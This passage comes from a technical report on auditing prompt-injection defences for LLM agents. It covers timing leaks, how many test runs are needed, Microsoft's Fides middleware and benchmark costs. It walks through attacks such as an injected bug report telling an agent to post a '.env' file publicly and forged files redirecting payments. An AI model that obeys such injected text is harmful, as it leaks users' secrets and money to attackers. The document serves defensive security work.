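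The records must also include timing if the vendor's claim covers it. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Alice approves the exact text of a reply, which the agent may send once. An attacker's email makes the model try to send some private data first. If the data differs from the approved reply, the runtime refuses the call, and the reply goes out at its usual step. If the two are identical, the runtime allows the call, and the text goes out one step early. The attacker receives the same single message in both cases, but its timing reveals whether the private data matches the reply.

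### Disclosures that the task requires

Some useful agents fail the basic test. For example, an agent that answers meeting requests with the user's free times will give different replies when the calendar is different.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* deals with this by adding a reference agent with the same plan and runtime but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The auditor then looks for secrets that an attacker can tell apart by using an injection but not by sending any message to the reference agent. An injected "send your calendar" passes the audit because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same calendar. An injection that adds a password reset code to the reply fails, since no meeting request would have revealed it.

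This method measures only what injections add, so it accepts the calendar disclosure even if the email wasn't a meeting request and the user would have objected. It also requires the agent to settle on a plan before reading untrusted text, so it doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses each call as it goes.

### Differences that are not leaks

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) shows how a paired comparison can mislead. The researchers compared 244 pairs of runs that differed only in the private data and contained no confirmed disclosure. They trained a classifier on 33 features of the agents' behaviour to tell the two runs in each pair apart. It did no better than chance early and late in the runs, but at an intermediate stage it was right 56.6% of the time, more often than luck would explain.

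The researchers traced this apparent leak through behaviour to the way they had built the data. They concluded that a definitive test would need a random order of generation or repeated runs. An auditor can also compare runs that use the same passport number. If those runs differ, something other than the secret is changing.

### How many runs are enough

With a live model, a leak may occur in only some runs. If it occurs independently in a fraction p of them, the chance of missing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs

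n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p).

For a leak that occurs in 1% of runs, this gives 298.07, so 299 runs are enough.

| Share of runs that leak | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a leak |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001% | About 3 million |

If the leak is visible only by comparison, each "run" here is a pair.

The same formula shows how little a clean result can rule out. After n independent trials with no leak, the true rate could still be as high as

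1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on 20 tasks, and none of the 140 combinations succeeded against GAAP. If these were independent trials, the true success rate could still be about 2.1%. The real limit is higher, because some of the attacks could work on only a few of the tasks. The one hidden in a list of coupons, for example, needs a purchase with coupons, which happens in 10% of them.

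Repeating a test is also less informative than adding a new one. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, resisted all 141 of the harder attacked runs with one model, but these were 47 combinations of task and attack, each run three times. They therefore based their estimate on 47 cases, which is consistent with attacks succeeding up to 7.6% of the time.

The choice of secrets matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose a plan leaks whether the passport number is above 500 million. Two random numbers fall on opposite sides of that threshold half the time, so ten random pairs would miss the leak only once in 1,024 attempts. But if a plan leaks only whether the number is exactly 123456789, a random pair has about a two-in-a-billion chance of exposing the leak. An auditor who can read the plan should choose values that make each condition true and values that make it false.

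### Why a zero cannot replace a proof

These calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of what the agent will face, but an attacker looks for cases that nobody tested. Supporting a claim about all runs therefore requires either checking every case or reasoning about the software in a way that covers every run.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, compare the difficulty of confirming that a language model leaks with that of certifying that it doesn't. Anyone with a leaking prompt can run it and quickly confirm the leak. Certifying that no prompt leaks is co-NP-complete in their general setting, so every known method takes an impractical amount of work in the worst case.

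The researchers also measured how often a limited search misses a leak. In 30 cases, a model revealed a planted secret in response to at least one of 4,096 prompts. An auditor who tried 256 of those prompts at random would be expected to miss the leak in 41% of these cases. Running prompts in batches instead of one at a time changed the verdict for one of 48 combinations of model and secret, so both halves of a paired test should use the same settings.

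A test may also fail to recognise a leak. In *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), the secret is a unique string, and a leak counts only if that exact string appears in the output. Alpay and Alpay point out that a result of zero doesn't prove that nothing leaked, because the model could have paraphrased the secret. A paired comparison would catch a paraphrase that changed with the secret.

Alpay and Alpay also record whether the secret was still in the model's prompt after the defence had acted. If q is the share of runs in which it was, the overall leak rate is

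q × p_open + (1 − q) × p_closed,

where p_open and p_closed are the leak rates with and without the secret in the prompt. Suppose one defence leaves the secret in 10% of prompts and the model leaks it in 20% of those runs. Another leaves it in every prompt and the model leaks it 2% of the time. Both have a leak rate of 2% if nothing leaks from the other prompts. But a better attack could raise the first rate to no more than 10%, while the second could rise to 100%.

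Tests are useful even when there is a proof, because they can reveal that the software doesn't match the proof's assumptions, and they can save work before a proof exists. In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014) used randomly generated programs to look for leaks in simple models of label-tracking computers. Their best methods quickly found counterexamples for more than 45 bugs. They stress that the random programs have to be well designed, since most random code never reaches an interesting case. The same approach would suit CaMeL and GAAP, whose plans are programs. A cooperative model would rarely write the five-line plan that defeats CaMeL's tracking, but a generator that often puts several conditional updates in a row could find it.

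### Auditing Fides in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes an experimental, Python-only version of Fides as middleware, which is software that sits between the model and its tools. Microsoft's documentation is detailed enough for a first audit.

Each piece of content has a trust label ("trusted" or "untrusted") and a secrecy label ("public", "private" or "user identity", from least to most secret). When the middleware combines data, it keeps the stricter value of each label. A developer can set a secrecy limit on each tool that sends data, and the middleware refuses a call if the conversation's secrecy label exceeds it.

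These labels are coarser than the sets of readers in Costa and colleagues' paper. Each limit applies to a whole tool, whoever the recipient is, so a general email tool can't be allowed to send a passport number to the airline but not to a friend. A developer could get around this by building a separate tool that sends data only to the airline.

Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker's report tells it to read ".env", a file of passwords and keys, and post the contents as a public comment:

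1. The agent reads the report, which the tool labels untrusted and public.
2. The model obeys the attacker and reads ".env", which the tool labels trusted and private.
3. The conversation is now untrusted and private. The comment tool has a limit of "public", so the middleware stops the post.

The protection depends on the label in step 2, which the developer of the file tool has to add. Unlabelled tool output defaults to "untrusted" and "public". Microsoft describes this default as failing closed, which is true for trust but not for secrecy. If the developer forgets the label, the contents of ".env" count as public, and the secrecy check lets the comment through. Setting the default to "user identity" would fix this, but the agent could then send very little until the developer had labelled every harmless tool.

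A rule about trust might still stop the comment, but Microsoft's documentation is unclear. It describes a list of tools that may run when the conversation is untrusted, yet the file tool in its example runs without being on the list. An auditor should test what happens to a tool that has no trust setting, and to a sending tool that has no secrecy limit.

| Setting | Default | Consequence for secrecy |
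|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of unlabelled tool output | Public | A forgotten label lets data out |
| Hide untrusted results from the main model | On | Trusted private files still reach the model and its provider |
| Block calls that break the policy | On | Stops the leak |
| Ask for approval instead of blocking | Off | If on, a person can allow the leak |
| Enforce the policy | On | If off, the middleware tracks labels but blocks nothing |
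| Keep an audit log | On | Records blocked calls and approval requests |

Microsoft's sample code changes two of these defaults. It shows untrusted text to the main model and asks for approval instead of blocking. A developer who copies the sample unchanged therefore gets weaker protection than the defaults provide. Microsoft recommends blocking in production.

The middleware can also send data to a second, quarantined model. The documentation doesn't describe any secrecy limit on the data sent in this call, so if another company runs that model, the developer has to decide whether that company may receive private data.

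An auditor could check most of this quickly with a paired test. The auditor runs the system twice, with a different password in ".env" each time, and has a scripted model try to post the password. If the file tool is labelled correctly, neither password should appear in a comment. The auditor then removes the label and repeats the test to see whether anything else stops the leak.

### What GAAP costs in money and time

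Stanley and colleagues measured GAAP's cost on two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDojo has 97 tasks, most of which an agent can plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks, all of which require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. These take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo tasks.

Neither benchmark can test GAAP's privacy protection. Both put private data in the user's request, which GAAP treats as a public text, and neither specifies who may receive which data. Stanley and colleagues therefore ran GAAP as if the user had approved every disclosure. The results show how much GAAP's way of planning reduces performance, but not the effect of refused permissions.

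| Both benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol | Unprotected agent | GAAP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running every task once | $28.25 | $80.78 | 2.9 |
| Average time per task | 28 seconds | 188 seconds | 6.7 |

This works out to about 18 cents per task without GAAP and 51 cents with it. Most of the increase comes from the text the model writes, which grew by a factor of 9.6. GAAP's plans include branches for situations that may never arise, and the model has to write all of them. A version that planned in ordinary Python was slower still, at 382 seconds per task. Stanley and colleagues expect a more concise planning language to reduce the cost. The times don't include how long a real user would take to answer GAAP's questions.

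GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as the unprotected agent, but 10% fewer AgentDyn tasks. On the researchers' own 20 tasks, where they did enforce permissions, it failed two more than the unprotected agent. In one failed task, the plan prohibited the model from repeating a checkout, so the agent gave up when the shop required a one-time passcode and another attempt.

The same paper lists a cost of $12.38 for CaMeL on AgentDojo and $21.96 for GAAP, but these figures aren't directly comparable. CaMeL ran on GPT-5, an older and cheaper model, because it performed much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, the same amount of text would have cost about $39.

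### What CaMeL and LLMbda complete

Garby and colleagues compared Randori with CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo. They ran each task three times with GPT-5.2 and no attacks.

| Agent | Tasks completed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, with label checks | 36 of 48 (75%) | 56% to 94% |
| CaMeL, without policy checks | 32 of 48 (67%) | 43% to 90% |
| CaMeL, with policy checks | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 11% to 64% |

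The intervals are wide because there are only 16 different tasks. The first two results are too close to rank the agents. CaMeL's drop when its checks are on is more convincing because it also occurred with a second model, where completions fell from 34 of 48 to 18.

The comparison favours Randori in one respect, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. Randori also uses endorsement to act on payment details it finds in files. But the model has to write Randori's plans in a language it has never seen, whereas CaMeL uses familiar Python.

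TypeGuard, a system similar to CaMeL but written in Haskell, also completes fewer tasks with its policies on. Garby and colleagues cite its drop from 15 to 8 of the 21 tasks in AgentDojo's messaging suite. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of the tasks require data flows that no secure policy would allow. Some of the lost tasks were therefore correctly refused, but the benchmark counts them as failures.

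CaMeL also needs preparation that the scores don't reflect. Its planner writes the code that processes a tool's output before the tool runs, so it needs the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that getting reasonable results required adding these formats to every tool description, which it describes as a modest, one-time job.

### Two successful attacks on a proven system

Randori's security theorems are machine-checked, yet the attack succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both runs used GPT-5.2, and in both a forged file specified whom the agent should pay.

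These attacks don't contradict the theorems, which guarantee that secrets won't reach public outputs. The attacker got a payment but learned no secret. The plan had endorsed the file's contents in advance, so the payment tool accepted the attacker's instructions as trusted. Without endorsement, Randori blocked this attack but also couldn't pay genuine bills from files.

The other 1,294 runs are weaker evidence about confidentiality than they seem. The banking attacks mostly try to cause wrongful actions, such as sending money to the attacker. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack also needs a tool that the plan would normally not include. Such an attack fails whether or not the runtime checks labels, because the agent wrote the plan before reading the attacker's text. Only 423 of the 1,296 runs involved the other 47 combinations. On those combinations, CaMeL resisted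 the attack in 138 of 141 runs with one model and all 141 with another, even with its policy checks off, so the suite can hardly show whether label checks work.

Benchmarks can also count failed attacks as successful. Garby and colleagues report that AgentDojo's scoring code marked CaMeL as failing one test because CaMeL had quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the code counted as obeying the attacker.

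### Why CaMeL scored zero on AgentDyn

Li and colleagues report that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks with any model they tried, while an unprotected agent using GPT-4o completed 53%. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but an agent that does nothing would get the same security score.

They attribute the zero to CaMeL's fixed program, which can't adapt when, for example, a shop's checkout page requires the agent to log in first. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning, so this problem has little effect on CaMeL's scores there.

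GAAP also tracks labels, but it can request a new plan, and it came within 10% of the unprotected agent on AgentDyn. This result supports Li and colleagues' explanation, although GAAP had permission for every disclosure in that test.

Two later papers repeat the zero result without checking it. Stanley and colleagues cite it as a reason not to run CaMeL on AgentDyn. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark paper, left CaMeL out because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each set of tasks. Anyone repeating the test should first write those policies and document the tools' output formats, since a poor set-up could also produce a zero.

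### Completing more tasks without approval

Costa and colleagues' 2025 results for Fides are now mainly of historical interest. In 2026, Kolluri and colleagues measured Fides again alongside Prudentia, their agent that plans around the policy, and argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair. Those comparisons counted a task as failed if a secure agent needed a person's approval, but let the unprotected agent take any action without asking.

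Kolluri and colleagues instead measured the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k approvals:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with k approvals or fewer) / (all tasks).

In this comparison, the basic agent also had to ask for approval before every consequential action, as many commercial agents do. With o3-mini and no approvals, the basic agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%. Fides completed 50.1%, and Prudentia 59.1%.

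Prudentia uses the same label checks as Fides, so the improvement comes from better planning. Prudentia shows the model the policy for each tool and the label on its own conversation. Before the model opens a variable containing untrusted text, it must explain why and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. This discourages it from reading text that would block its next step.

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals per run of the benchmark and Fides needed 36.8. When the number of approvals was unlimited, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and Fides completed 75.7%. The researchers assumed that a person would approve every harmless call and stop every attack, so these figures don't account for careless approvals.

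Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit while reading attackers' posts. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of tests, depending on the model and site. No attack diverted Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. It also completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in every case. On Reddit with o4-mini, for example, it completed 64% of tasks, compared with 36% for the basic agent, because the planner never saw the distracting instructions.

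WASP is an easy case for this design. Its users ask the agent only to comment or vote on a post, so the planner never has to read what anyone wrote. If a user asked for a reply to the post's arguments, the agent would have to read the post, and Prudentia might then have to ask for approval.
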